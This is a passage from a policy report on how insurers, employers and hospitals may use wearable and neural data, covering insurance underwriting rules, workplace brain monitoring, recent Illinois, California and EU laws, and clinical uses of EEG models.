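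Insurers judge whether a disability claimant is too ill to work largely from medical records, which may include a sleep study or an EEG. A watch could add months of daily movement data. In 2014 a Canadian law firm planned to use a client's Fitbit data to show how much less active she had become after an accident. An insurer could also use such data to dispute a claim, but movement is a poor measure of the ability to work, because someone with chronic pain might walk 8,000 steps on Saturday and be unable to sit at a desk on Monday.

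### Which US insurers may use health status

The table shows the main federal rules. State laws can be stricter.

| Type of insurance | Can an applicant's health affect acceptance or price? | Does federal genetic non-discrimination law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual and small-employer health plans | No. Premiums can vary only with age, location, family size and tobacco use | Yes |
| Large-employer health plans | Not for an individual employee, though the group's past claims can affect the employer's price | Yes |
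| Life, disability and long-term care | Yes | No |

Wellness programmes are an exception to the rule that employer health plans cannot charge people more for being ill. An employer can generally tie up to 30% of the cost of cover to a health goal, provided it offers an alternative to people who cannot reasonably meet the goal. If cover for one employee costs $9,000 a year, what she pays can vary by up to $2,700. Wearable data can therefore affect what someone pays for health cover.

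The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information, but it does not cover other types of insurance, as Milbank Memorial Fund's *From Fraternities to DNA* explains. It also does not cover brain or wearable data, because it defines genetic information by its source, mainly genetic tests and family medical history. GINA therefore applies to a genetic test that shows a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease, but not to a dementia risk computed from a night's sleep recording, even if that risk is higher.

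This gap matters little in ordinary health insurance, where the rules on health status already prevent insurers from using the dementia score. It matters more in states that have extended genetic bans to life or long-term care insurance, where an insurer could be barred from using the gene test but free to use the sleep score. Canada has a similar problem with its Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017. In *How Old Are You, Actuarily?*, Rud and Uberoi (2025) argue that the law has not kept up with epigenetic age, an estimate of biological ageing from chemical marks on DNA that actuaries now use to assess risk.

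### Wearable mortality scores

Klarity, an analytics company, sells insurers a mortality score based on activity, sleep and heart-rate data from watches and phones. It built the score on 12 years of health data covering more than six million life years, according to Actuarial Post's *Underwriting accuracy boosted by wearable health technology*. (One person followed for one year contributes one life year.)

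Bahna-Nolan and colleagues at the consultancy WTW used data from NHANES, a US government health survey, to compare this score with the risk classes that life insurers normally use for nonsmokers. Of the people in the second-best class, 34% had better scores and death rates similar to those of the best class. Another 13% had worse scores and death rates closer to those of the standard class, which gets no discount for good health. An insurer using the score would have reason to charge the first group less and the second group more. Step counts and time spent active were more strongly related to mortality than some traditional measures, including cholesterol and body mass index.

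WTW is Klarity's business partner, so this test is not independent. Unlike insurance applicants, the survey participants had no reason to manipulate their scores. The death rates are averages, so some of the 130 people facing higher premiums would outlive most of the 340.

Klarity and the reinsurer Munich Re have also studied data from UK Biobank, which followed more than 500,000 volunteers for over a decade. Their measures included steps, inactivity, heart rate and sleep duration, according to Claims Journal's *Smartwatches Measuring Mortality Risks Are New Tool for Insurers* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that people who walked at least 7,000 steps a day had a significantly lower risk of death. An insurer can use this association to sort applicants by risk, but it does not establish how much walking lengthens life, because people who are already ill walk less. A discount for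 walking saves lives only if walking itself lowers the risk of death.

These scores use familiar summaries such as daily steps, and nothing published about them describes a foundation model. *SensorFM* (Liu and McDuff, 2026) presents Google's model as a tool for health prediction and a personal health assistant, not for underwriting. An insurer could be using such a model privately, since few publish their underwriting methods. But life insurers seem to be at an early stage of using even conventional wearable data in underwriting. In Coverager's *Klarity and Munich Re Life US Analyze Third-Party and Wearable Data*, the two companies advise insurers to run a pilot first to learn how many customers would take part.

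### The actuarial argument

Insurers justify using such scores by arguing that people should pay in line with their expected cost. If a policy pays $100,000 on death, someone with a 0.2% chance of dying this year has an expected cost of $200, and someone with a 0.3% chance has an expected cost of $300. Charging both $250 makes the first person subsidise the second. Insurers add that better predictions help them estimate expected cost more accurately, and that if they cannot use them, low-risk customers will leave. Premiums would then rise for those who remain, causing more people to leave, a process called adverse selection. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Potential Economic Impact of a Ban on the Use of Genetic Information* describes the same position on gene tests, which insurers want to treat like any other medical information.

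The claim about fairness is the most disputed. On the solidarity view, people buy insurance to share the cost of bad luck, and being likely to fall ill is itself bad luck. A woman who inherits a weak heart would then face a higher premium on top of poor health. Supporters of risk-based pricing can answer that customers should not have to subsidise risks that other people choose to take. This argument is reasonable for smoking but weaker for most of what a watch records. Step counts, for example, depend partly on choice and partly on disability, night shifts and caring for relatives. SensorFM's embeddings also contain information about whether people work, have a disability or receive Medicaid, so an insurer using a score built from them could charge people for their circumstances.

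Economists can also object that more accurate risk scores may make each premium fairer in the actuarial sense while leaving people less protected overall. Before anyone can predict who will develop heart disease, everyone can insure against it at the same price. Once a test can identify the people at high risk, they may no longer be able to afford cover. Friedman argues in *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off* that a new test can make an inborn risk uninsurable, and that the loss of insurance could outweigh the benefit of knowing one's risk.

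The claim about accuracy is sound in principle, but the data have to predict risk accurately for the insurer's own applicants and add information to the measurements it already takes. The WTW test is some evidence that simple activity data do this for mortality. There is no comparable evidence for EEG, and the best results for predicting disease from overnight recordings came mainly from patients at sleep clinics.

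Whether banning a risk score would make customers leave depends on what they know about their own risk. Adverse selection arises when customers know more about their risk than the insurer does, as RAND's *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure* explains. If only the insurer could compute a mortality score from a customer's pulse recordings, the customer would not know whether she was a good or bad risk, and banning the score would give her no new reason to leave. An insurer that ignored the score while its competitors used it would lose its healthiest customers to competitors with lower prices, but a ban on all insurers using it would prevent this.

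Many customers do know something about their health. A watch displays its owner's steps and resting heart rate, and a health assistant based on SensorFM might one day report that she has a high risk of heart disease. The insurers' argument becomes stronger as customers learn more from such products.

### What happened when countries banned genetic data

Bans on genetic data are the closest precedent. In the University of Guelph's *Why Insurers Are Wrong About Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Law* (2017), an economist argues that a ban would cause serious trouble only if a significant share of applicants had tests showing a high risk and this knowledge made them buy substantially more insurance than other people. The economist considers this highly unlikely.

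People respond to bad genetic news by buying insurance. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) cites a study in which people carrying the gene for Huntington's disease were five times as likely as others to own long-term care insurance. But fewer than one person in 10,000 carries the gene, so even a large response adds little to an insurer's total costs.

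Newer genetic scores add up the effects of a million or more variants and give everyone a risk estimate, not just the few people with a rare mutation. Azevedo and colleagues used data on nearly 500,000 people to estimate what would happen to critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum on diagnosis, if customers knew these scores and insurers could not use them. With today's scores, and assuming that every customer knew their own, adverse selection was noticeable, but for most contracts it was weaker than in markets that had collapsed. With the scores they expect in future, it was at least as strong as in those markets.

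Their prostate cancer example shows why. Suppose a 35-year-old man buys a policy that pays $100,000 if he is diagnosed by age 65. An insurer that cannot use genetic data puts him in a standard class with an average risk of about 5.2%, so the expected payout is about $5,200. Even under the researchers' cautious assumption about future scores, risks within this class would range from 0.4% at the 5th percentile to 16.5% at the 95th, with expected payouts of $400 and $16,500. If the men know their own risks, those at high risk have far more reason to buy the policy than those at low risk.

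So far, actual markets show no such damage. Azevedo and colleagues note that critical illness insurance is growing and does not appear to suffer from adverse selection, probably because most people have not had a genetic test. Canada's experience cannot show what a fully enforced ban on genetic discrimination would do, because insurers there have only partly followed the law. The Conversation's *Canada’s Genetic Non-Discrimination Act has had only a limited impact* reports that researchers at McGill University reviewed application forms from 16 life insurers, almost half of those in Québec, and found that the ban had changed underwriting only modestly.

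The evidence therefore supports banning insurers from using scores that customers don't have, though lawmakers would have reason to review the ban if accurate personal risk estimates become common. The UK, the Netherlands and Sweden already generally ban the use of genetic data but allow it for very large policies or certain disorders. Similar limits on wearable and neural data would protect people buying ordinary cover, while making it harder for someone who privately knows they are at high risk to buy an unusually large policy.

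### When silence becomes a bad sign

A law might let customers volunteer their scores but forbid insurers to demand them. Customers can still lose the choice of whether to share their scores, through a process called unravelling.

Suppose five customers have expected costs of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500 a year. Each knows their own score and can prove it for free. If a customer discloses their score, the insurer charges them their own expected cost. It charges each silent customer the average expected cost of the silent group.

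| Round | Expected costs of silent customers | Premium for silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100, $200, $300, $400, $500 | $300 | The $100 and $200 customers |
| 2 | $300, $400, $500 | $400 | The $300 customer |
| 3 | $400, $500 | $450 | The $400 customer |
| 4 | $500 | $500 | Nobody |

By the end, everyone pays what they would pay if disclosure were compulsory, even though the insurer never asked anyone to disclose anything. The last customer can still keep her score private, but the insurer can already infer it from her silence.

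In practice unravelling is often incomplete, because some customers have no data to disclose. Suppose there are ten customers, two at each cost level from $100 to $500, and only one of each pair owns a watch. The watch owners with costs of $100, $200 and $300 disclose. The silent group then contains the other two watch owners and the five people without a watch, and its average cost is about $343. Unravelling stops there, because the $400 watch owner is better off staying silent. But the people without a watch now pay $343 instead of $300, including one whose expected cost is only $100. As more people buy watches and disclose, the average cost of the silent group rises, and those still without a watch pay more.

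### Illinois SB 2994

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2994* (2026), which Senator Rachel Ventura introduced in January as an amendment to the state's genetic privacy act, would have written this kind of exception into law for neural data. It would have stopped insurers from seeking neurotechnology data for accident and health policies or using it in underwriting, which the bill defined to include wellness discounts. Makers of consumer devices would also have needed a customer's written consent before sharing data with a health or life insurer.

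However, an insurer could have considered neurotechnology data that a person submitted voluntarily if the data were "favorable to the individual", wording that the bill extended from genetic tests. If an insurer had rewarded people for normal EEG results, those who submitted none would have become a worse risk on average, as in the example. The insurer could then have charged them more without any data from them, so the ban on unfavourable data would have given them little protection.

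It is unclear how far insurers could have used the exception, because the bill's separate ban on underwriting with neurotechnology data did not mention it, and a discount for a good EEG counts as underwriting under the bill's definition. Federal law would also have prevented most health insurers from offering such a discount outside a wellness programme. The exception would probably have mattered most for policies outside those federal rules, such as accident cover. Few people own EEG headsets, so unravelling would have been slow at first. A safer rule would bar insurers from using any neural data, good or bad, to set prices, although people with good results would then lose a possible discount.

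The bill also had large gaps. Its underwriting ban exempted most long-term care policies, for which a prediction of dementia would be most useful to an insurer. Its definition of neurotechnology data excluded movement, breathing rate and other physical effects of nerve activity, so an insurer could still have used most of what a watch records. In March, Ventura's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2994* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) proposed deleting that exclusion. The change might have brought some watch data within the ban, because the main definition included "data associated with neural activity". The amendment and the bill went back to the Senate's assignments committee on 22 May, and LegiScan's *IL SB2994* (2026) lists the bill as dead in committee.

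### The Illinois biomarker law

On the day SB 2994 stalled, the Illinois House voted 101–0 for a related bill on biomarkers, SB 2886. The governor signed it on 24 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB2886* (2026). It amends the same genetic privacy act and may cover some wearable data, although it does not mention watches or brain recordings.

The answer depends on two definitions set out by the law firm Covington. "Biomarker testing" means analysing a sample of tissue, blood or other fluid, which excludes watches and EEG headsets. But a "biomarker" is any characteristic objectively measured and evaluated as an indicator of normal or disease processes. A resting heart rate fits that definition, and an abnormal EEG rhythm might too.

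The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2886* forbids insurers to seek information from biomarker testing for accident and health policies, so it does not clearly stop them from asking for watch data. But its underwriting ban covers protected health information that is "a biomarker", which could stop a health insurer from using a customer's resting heart rate to set her premium. A court might read "biomarker" more narrowly, because the only examples in the definition are gene mutations and protein expression. The law is also harder to apply to an embedding, since no single number in it indicates anything by itself.

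People can sue under the act and recover at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so insurers have a reason to take the wider reading seriously. But SB 2886 keeps the exception for favourable results that people volunteer, its underwriting ban exempts most long-term care policies, and its insurance rules focus on accident and health cover. Another proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2799* (2026), would ban life, disability and long-term care insurers from pricing on genetic information, but it does not address biomarkers or neural data.

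### What the European Health Data Space prohibits

The European Health Data Space is an EU system for sharing health data, including for research. Organisations will be able to apply to national health data access bodies for permits to use patient records and other data. The European Commission's *Reuse of health data* lists fitness trackers among the sources. This data would be attractive to developers of foundation models, and the rules allow them to train algorithms as part of health research.

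Article 54 of the EU regulation forbids anyone to use data obtained under a permit to exclude people from insurance or change their premiums. It also bans using the data for other decisions that harm individuals or groups and have legal, economic or similarly serious effects. These rules apply from 26 March 2029, when they will cover data from wellness apps and medical devices. Some other types of data, including genetic data and data from research cohorts, will be added on 26 March 2031.

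Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) point out in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* that the ban is broader than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions because it also covers human decisions. In this non-binding guidance, they advise access bodies to treat automated profiling for health insurance as a warning sign in an application. They admit that enforcement will be difficult, because applicants are unlikely to declare a prohibited purpose and an authority may discover the misuse only after people have been harmed. They suggest requiring a binding declaration from each applicant, and access bodies can fine those who break the rules.

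The ban in Article 54 applies only to data obtained through the system. A life insurer that collects watch data directly from its customers does not need a permit, so the ban does not restrict how it uses that data, although the GDPR and national insurance law still apply. It is less clear whether the ban covers models trained on permit data. Suppose a university uses such data to train a model that predicts heart disease, publishes the model, and an insurer later runs it on its own customers' recordings. The insurer could argue that it never processed any permit data. Access bodies could reduce this risk by granting permits for model training only if the model's licence forbids its use in insurance decisions.

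## Employment: hiring, monitoring and dismissal

Some employers record their workers' brain activity, mostly to detect fatigue in people who drive or operate heavy machinery. Others use software to judge how well workers concentrate or how they feel. There is no public record of an employer using a foundation model trained on neural or wearable data to choose among applicants.

The closest documented selection tools use signals other than neural or physiological data. A legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) describes HireVue software that scored applicants on tone of voice and word choice in video interviews. It also reports that algorithms predict whether existing workers will quit, become pregnant or try to organise a union, and that these predictions influence job assignments and promotions. Wearable data can help detect pregnancy, so an employer could in principle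 make that prediction using data from a worker's watch.

### Fatigue headsets in mines and on railways

SmartCap is an EEG headband that estimates how alert its wearer is. Wenco, which sells safety equipment to mines, markets it to warn people when they are becoming tired or distracted. The mining company BHP has described drivers wearing such caps in more than 150 trucks at its Escondida copper mine in Chile. Because SmartCap is older than the EEG foundation models, its use shows that employers will buy brain monitoring but doesn't show that they have adopted those models.

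Besides warning the wearer, the headband can supply data to the employer. In marketing quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), Wenco tells buyers that they own the real-time data, which is in the cloud, and offers a management application for monitoring and reports. A mine could therefore build a fatigue record for each driver and later use it to decide who keeps their job.

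Wenco calls its measurements highly accurate. The committee considered it an open question whether such tools work as advertised, and no independent trial seems to have shown that EEG headsets reduce accidents.

The best-known railway example comes from a press report that nobody has independently confirmed. In April 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed line wore caps with brain sensors made by Deayea, and that the company claimed the caps detected fatigue with more than 90% accuracy. The newspaper also reported that an electricity company in Zhejiang had linked brain monitoring to a rise in profits of about two billion yuan. Neither company published data that would let outsiders check these figures, and profits can rise for other reasons.

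Even a headset with a true accuracy of 90% could be a poor drowsiness alarm. Suppose it judges each minute of a driver's eight-hour shift, and the driver is dangerously drowsy for five of the 480 minutes. If the headset correctly classifies 90% of drowsy minutes and 90% of alert ones, it gives four or five correct alarms and about 47 false ones. A driver who hears a false alarm about every ten minutes will probably learn to ignore the headset.

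There is better evidence for cameras that watch a driver's eyes and face. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues studied such a system in commercial trucks in *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations* (2017). Alarms in the cab reduced fatigue events by about two-thirds, and by about 95% when the system also alerted the company. This is a good argument for alerting the employer as well as the driver, although the study counted fatigue events rather than crashes. An employer that receives alerts to prevent a crash still does not need an archive of brain recordings.

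### Focus-tracking earbuds and emotion monitoring

Emotiv, the company in the Chilean case, introduced EEG earbuds called the MN8 in 2019 and marketed them to employers as a way to track stress and attention. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes Emotiv's sales argument that understanding a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" is the key to a better return on investment. This evidence does not show how many employers bought the earbuds or whether anyone who wore them worked better.

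Emotion monitoring in call centres is better documented, although it relies on voices rather than neural data. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions, the insurers MetLife and Humana used software from Cogito, now part of Verint, to check whether call-centre workers sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors received reports showing which workers the software had corrected most often. The federation was campaigning to ban such tools, but its description is specific enough to show how easily coaching software can be used to rank staff.

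Some products that sound similar may not infer emotions. HR Dive reports that Burger King's "Patty" assistant, which runs in employees' headsets, can identify phrases associated with friendliness. The company says it uses the tool for coaching, not to track individuals. A system that checks whether a worker said "thank you" measures the worker's words, which may not reflect how they feel.

### Three conditions for a selection tool

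An employer should use a score to choose or remove people only if the score meets three conditions:

1. It measures something the job requires.
2. It predicts performance better than the tools the employer already has.
3. It does not reveal a disability, except where the disability itself prevents someone from doing the job.

The exception exists because some legitimate tests, such as an eyesight test for drivers, reveal impairments. A brain or wearable recording is different because it can reveal conditions unrelated to the requirement being tested, and someone can search the recording for them later.

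A fatigue alert for a train driver clearly meets the first condition. To meet the second, it would have to improve on what railways can already learn from duty hours, time of day, cameras and the vigilance devices fitted to many trains, which stop the train if the driver fails to respond. EEG might do this by detecting drowsiness before a driver stops responding, but that needs to be tested on working railways. Whether the alert meets the third condition depends on the headset's design. A headset that computes the alert itself and deletes the recording reveals little else, but one that uploads the EEG gives the railway data that could show signs of epilepsy.

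A stress score for a call-centre worker fails the first condition because the job requires dealing well with callers, which many people do while stressed. Employers can already measure resolved calls and complaints, so the score would also have to predict performance better than these measures do. The score could reveal an anxiety disorder or the effects of medication. The stress may also come from the employer's own targets, in which case the worker would be penalised for a problem the employer caused. An employer that wants to reduce stress could run an anonymous survey instead.

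Conscientiousness is a more plausible selection criterion because careful, reliable people tend to perform better, but the relationship is modest. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) reports an average correlation of 0.19 between conscientiousness and job performance, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.33 for work samples.

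A score computed from a recording would do worse still, because it only estimates the questionnaire result. Dubois and colleagues could not reliably predict conscientiousness from fMRI. Suppose a future model did as well for conscientiousness as theirs did for openness, with a correlation of 0.24. If the score is related to performance only through conscientiousness, the expected correlation with performance is:

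r = 0.24 × 0.19 ≈ 0.05

Such a score would put about 51% of applicants in the correct half for performance. Adding it to a structured interview would raise the correlation with performance from 0.420 to about 0.422, if the score were independent of the interview. The score might predict performance better if it picked up something else, such as poor health or a second job. But then it would no longer be a conscientiousness score, and the employer could be rejecting people because of a disability.

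### Why consent to an employer is weak

An employee who refuses to wear a headset may lose wages that she cannot easily replace. An applicant has even less bargaining power, because the employer can choose someone else without giving a reason. A signed consent form does not show what either would have chosen if they could have refused without consequence.

Refusing can also look suspicious. If 95 of 100 drivers agree to wear a fatigue-monitoring headset, the employer may suspect the other five of hiding something, even if their only objection is privacy. The same unravelling can affect insurance customers who keep their scores to themselves. A promise not to punish refusal helps only if managers never learn who refused.

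Workers also cannot know what they are agreeing to, because an employer that keeps embeddings can fit new probes to them years later. A trade union agreement is better than individual consent, since a union can demand evidence, limit storage and threaten to withdraw, but it does little for applicants, whom the union usually does not represent. Laws that prohibit particular uses therefore protect workers better than laws that only require permission.

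### Medical examinations and lie detectors in US law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts medical examinations by employers with at least 15 employees. The rules depend on the stage of employment:

| Stage | What the ADA allows |
|---|---|
| Before a job offer | No medical examinations or questions about disability |
| After a conditional offer | Medical examinations, if everyone entering the same type of job has one |
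| During employment | Examinations that are job-related and consistent with business necessity, and voluntary health programmes |

An EEG would probably count as a medical examination, which would prevent an employer from using one to screen applicants before an offer. A personality score based on watch data might count too. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a psychological test was a medical examination because it could reveal mental illness, although the employer said it used the test only to measure personality traits. The decision binds courts in only three states, but its reasoning fits embeddings that contain information about disability and medication.

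Federal law is most permissive after a conditional offer, when an employer may examine every new recruit without showing that the examination is relevant to the job. If the employer then withdraws an offer because of a disability, it must show that its reason is job-related and consistent with business necessity. California requires the examination itself to meet that standard.

A railway would have a reasonable case for monitoring its drivers for fatigue, because a drowsy driver can kill people, but a call centre would struggle to show that it needs to know its workers' stress levels.

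In December 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work, published a fact sheet on workplace wearables. It gave EEG as an example of a test that could be a medical examination, and warned employers against acting on inferences, such as that an employee is pregnant. The agency removed the fact sheet from its website in early 2025, after the change of administration. The ADA did not change, so employers have the same duties but less guidance on how to meet them.

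The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or employees. Its definition of a lie detector covers polygraphs and any similar device used to give an opinion on someone's honesty, so an EEG headset sold for that purpose would qualify. The act allows some security firms, drug companies and employers investigating theft to use polygraphs, but no other lie detectors. Government employers are exempt. Workers cannot sign away their rights under the act in an employment contract. A conscientiousness score probably falls outside the act, unless the vendor presents it as a measure of honesty.

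### What California's AB 1883 bans

The failed Illinois bill SB 2994 would also have restricted employers' use of neural data, and California has now passed a law that does so. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans employers from using AI-based surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict someone's emotional state, or to collect neural data. The emotion ban is use-based, while the neural-data ban is source-based.

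The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), uses the same definition of neural data as California's privacy law. The definition covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. The text defines a surveillance tool as almost any device or system that collects data about employees by means other than a person watching them directly. The law applies to public and private employers, but exempts some aerospace and defence work where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with federal law or a federal contract.

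Both bans apply only to tools that use AI. The definition of AI is broad, and software that turns EEG into a fatigue or attention score would almost certainly meet it. A recorder that only stores raw EEG might not, so an employer could argue that it had collected the recordings without AI and analysed them later with a separate model. If the employer planned both steps together, the state would have a good reply, because the definition of a surveillance tool is also broad and includes any "system".

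The law does not cover job applicants. It protects employees, defined as people employed by an employer, and to employ someone means to "engage, suffer, or permit to work". Earlier versions might have helped applicants because they defined employers partly by their control over "access to work or job opportunities", but lawmakers deleted those words in August. Someone working a trial shift might count as an employee, and an existing employee seeking promotion does. An ordinary applicant asked to wear a headset in an interview has to rely on other laws, such as the ADA.

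The ban covers heart-rate data when an employer uses AI to infer emotions from them. The first version of the bill named heart rate and skin conductance in its definition of emotion recognition. Lawmakers removed that definition, but the final ban applies to all signals because it names none. A watch-based stress score is therefore probably illegal, although the law does not define "emotional state" and an employer might argue that stress is a bodily condition. Predicting fatigue, pregnancy or heart disease from heart rate is not inferring emotion. Pulse readings are also unlikely to count as neural data under either this law or the state's privacy law.

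### What lawmakers removed

The bill became much narrower between February and August 2026, as the versions collected by CalMatters show.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| AI tools able to infer emotion or collect neural data | Banned if they had the capability | Banned only if used for that purpose |
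| Inferences from the way someone walks | Banned | Not covered |
| Face recognition | Banned except for unlocking devices or areas, and later banned only for inferences used to discipline or dismiss | Not covered |
| Inferring protected characteristics, such as disability | Banned | Not covered |
| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed | Express right removed |
| Maximum penalty | $500 per employee for each violation | $500 for each violation |

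The removal of contractors matters in haulage, where many drivers are self-employed. The loss of the rule on protected characteristics matters even more for wearable foundation models, because without it AB 1883 does not stop an employer from using watch data to infer that an employee has a disability. Other California law forbids disability discrimination, but the employee would have to discover the inference and connect it to the employer's decision.

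Some published summaries do not reflect the last changes to the regulations. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) describes a ban on tools that *can* infer emotions or collect neural data, but the final text regulates what employers use the tools for. An employer may therefore keep a tool if it has switched off the emotion-recognition feature. An inspector will find it harder to check whether the feature is off than whether it exists.

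### Whether fatigue headsets remain legal in California

The law does not prohibit a surveillance tool used "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reads this clause as allowing safety tools only if they fall outside the ban, which would make an AI-based EEG headset illegal even for a truck driver. But HR Dive reads it as permitting tools that ensure safety, which would allow the headset.

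The wider reading of the exception seems more likely, because on the narrow reading the clause would merely permit what the law had not banned. Lawmakers also deleted a condition in an earlier version that expressly excluded AI tools that made inferences from neural data from the safety exception. The narrow reading is still arguable, because the Assembly committee had named SmartCap as an example of the neurotechnology that concerned it, and California courts tend to interpret labour laws in workers' favour. Until a court or the Labor Commissioner decides, a mine that uses such headsets takes a legal risk.

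If safety tools are exempt from the ban, employers' claims about a tool's purpose will need careful checking. An employer might call a headset that monitors stress a safety tool because stressed workers make mistakes, and the same argument could cover almost any mental state. Requiring evidence of a specific danger and barring other uses of the recordings would keep employers from using the exemption to avoid the ban.

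### Penalties and enforcement

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce AB 1883, with penalties of up to $500 for each violation. As Barnes & Thornburg point out, the total depends on whether officials count violations by employee, by use or by incident. The penalty clause no longer includes the words "per employee", so the method of counting is unclear. If a company made 200 drivers wear a banned headset for 250 shifts each, the maximum penalty would be $100,000 if officials counted one violation per driver and $25 million if they counted every shift.

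The California Farm Bureau told members in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that employees could sue under the bill, but lawmakers had removed that right in August. Employees may still be able to sue, because the final text lists an employee among those who may recover a penalty, and a separate California law lets workers sue on the state's behalf over many labour violations. It is unsettled whether either provision helps a worker here.

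### The employers' case against AB 1883

Business groups argued that a blanket ban would stop useful technology as well as harmful technology. Their examples included in-vehicle tools that detect unsafe driving, software that recognises shouting or calls for help, and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They accepted that employers' use of such tools to punish people might need limits. Local governments added that the bill defined surveillance tools broadly enough to include security cameras, identity badges and messaging software, and that it could hamper investigations into fraud or threats of violence. The County of Fresno warned of lawsuits and heavy penalties.

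Most of these objections became much weaker when lawmakers narrowed the bill. A badge reader or security camera does not violate the final law unless the employer uses AI with it to infer emotions or collect neural data. The objection about shouting remains reasonable, since software that detects anger in a voice to summon help infers an emotion. Such software would be lawful under the wider safety exception but perhaps not under the narrower one. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, replied that employers could achieve the same goals in other ways. That seems right for customer service, where a manager can listen to a call, but is less certain for a driver alone at night.

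A ban on collecting brain recordings, with a clearly written safety exception, would stop employers from building up archives of them while still allowing a headset that only warns its wearer. AB 1883 comes close to this, but its safety clause is badly drafted. Employers could also argue that the law should have restricted decisions instead of sensors. That would leave room for the headset, but a rule on decisions alone would let employers build up the archives.

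### Automated dismissal under SB 947

On the same day, Newsom signed SB 947, a revised version of the "No Robo Bosses Act" he had vetoed in 2025 (Marr, *Punching In*, 2026). The law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information.

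This requirement applies whatever data the system uses, so it could help a driver whose employer dismissed her because of a fatigue score from a watch. Her manager would need evidence beyond the score, such as an alertness test or a record of driving errors. A second score computed from the same embedding should not be enough, because it would probably repeat the first one's mistakes. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties. The cost of checking is easier to justify for a dismissal than for a minor warning. An employer that cannot find supporting evidence has good reason to doubt the score.

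SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. California's civil-rights rules on automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025, give applicants some protection. Under these rules, an automated test that is likely to reveal a disability can count as a medical inquiry.

### The EU's rules on emotion recognition and hiring

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as voice, facial expressions or heart rate, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike AB 1883, the ban also protects applicants, because the European Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace.

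The act does not count fatigue as an emotion, and its introductory text mentions systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The ban therefore does not cover a train driver's fatigue alert, but it probably covers the call-centre stress score. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, interpret the medical and safety exception narrowly and exclude general monitoring of stress, burnout or depression at work from it.

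A conscientiousness score is not an inference about emotion either, so an employer may use one, subject to the act's rules for high-risk systems. These rules cover AI used to select applicants, evaluate workers or decide on promotion and dismissal. They require risk management, suitable data, documentation and human oversight, and employers must tell workers about the system. The rules were due to apply to employment from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027. Even then, they will not require a vendor to show that its score predicts performance better than a structured interview, so a well-documented score that adds almost nothing to an interview could still be legal.

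## Clinical access: triage, treatment and coverage

Hospitals usually record a patient's brain activity to help that patient, whereas employers and insurers that ask for recordings have their own interests to protect. A ban that protects job applicants from a model could therefore harm patients. If the model finds seizures that staff would otherwise miss, a hospital that does not use it leaves those seizures untreated. Many patients already go without EEG monitoring because most US hospitals cannot run an EEG, according to Dina's *Only 27% of US hospitals can run an EEG. Epitel raised $26m* (2026).

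### Five decisions that a score could affect

A wrong score harms the patient much more in some medical decisions than in others. In prior authorisation, the last decision in the table, an insurer decides before treatment starts whether to pay for it.

| Decision | Possible use of a score | Cost to the patient if the score is wrongly low |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Marking possible seizures for a neurologist | A late or missed diagnosis |
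| Triage | Choosing whom staff check first or who gets a monitored bed | A delay that may cause lasting harm |
| Choice of treatment | Picking an antidepressant | Weeks on a less suitable treatment |
| Withdrawal of life support | Judging whether an unresponsive patient is aware or may recover | Death |
| Prior authorisation | Judging whether a treatment is likely to work | No treatment, unless the patient can pay |

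Only diagnostic use is well documented. US regulators have cleared several programs that mark possible seizures in EEG recordings, though most of these are conventional software. No hospital is publicly known to use a neural foundation model to ration beds or decide whether to withdraw life support, and no insurer is known to use one for prior authorisation.

A sensible principle for all five decisions is that a score may widen access to care but should not be the sole basis for denying it. Wrongly identifying a need for care usually leads to an unnecessary test, but missing a real need may deprive a patient, without their ever knowing, of a treatment that would have worked. Under this principle, doctors can still use imperfect models to find patients they would otherwise have missed.

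### The Piramidal pilot in intensive care

Intensive-care patients can have seizures with no visible movement, and long seizures can damage the brain. Machines record these patients' EEGs continuously, but staff typically check them only every one to two hours, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026). A technologist may need two hours to review one day's recording, which Piramidal's model can analyze in seconds.

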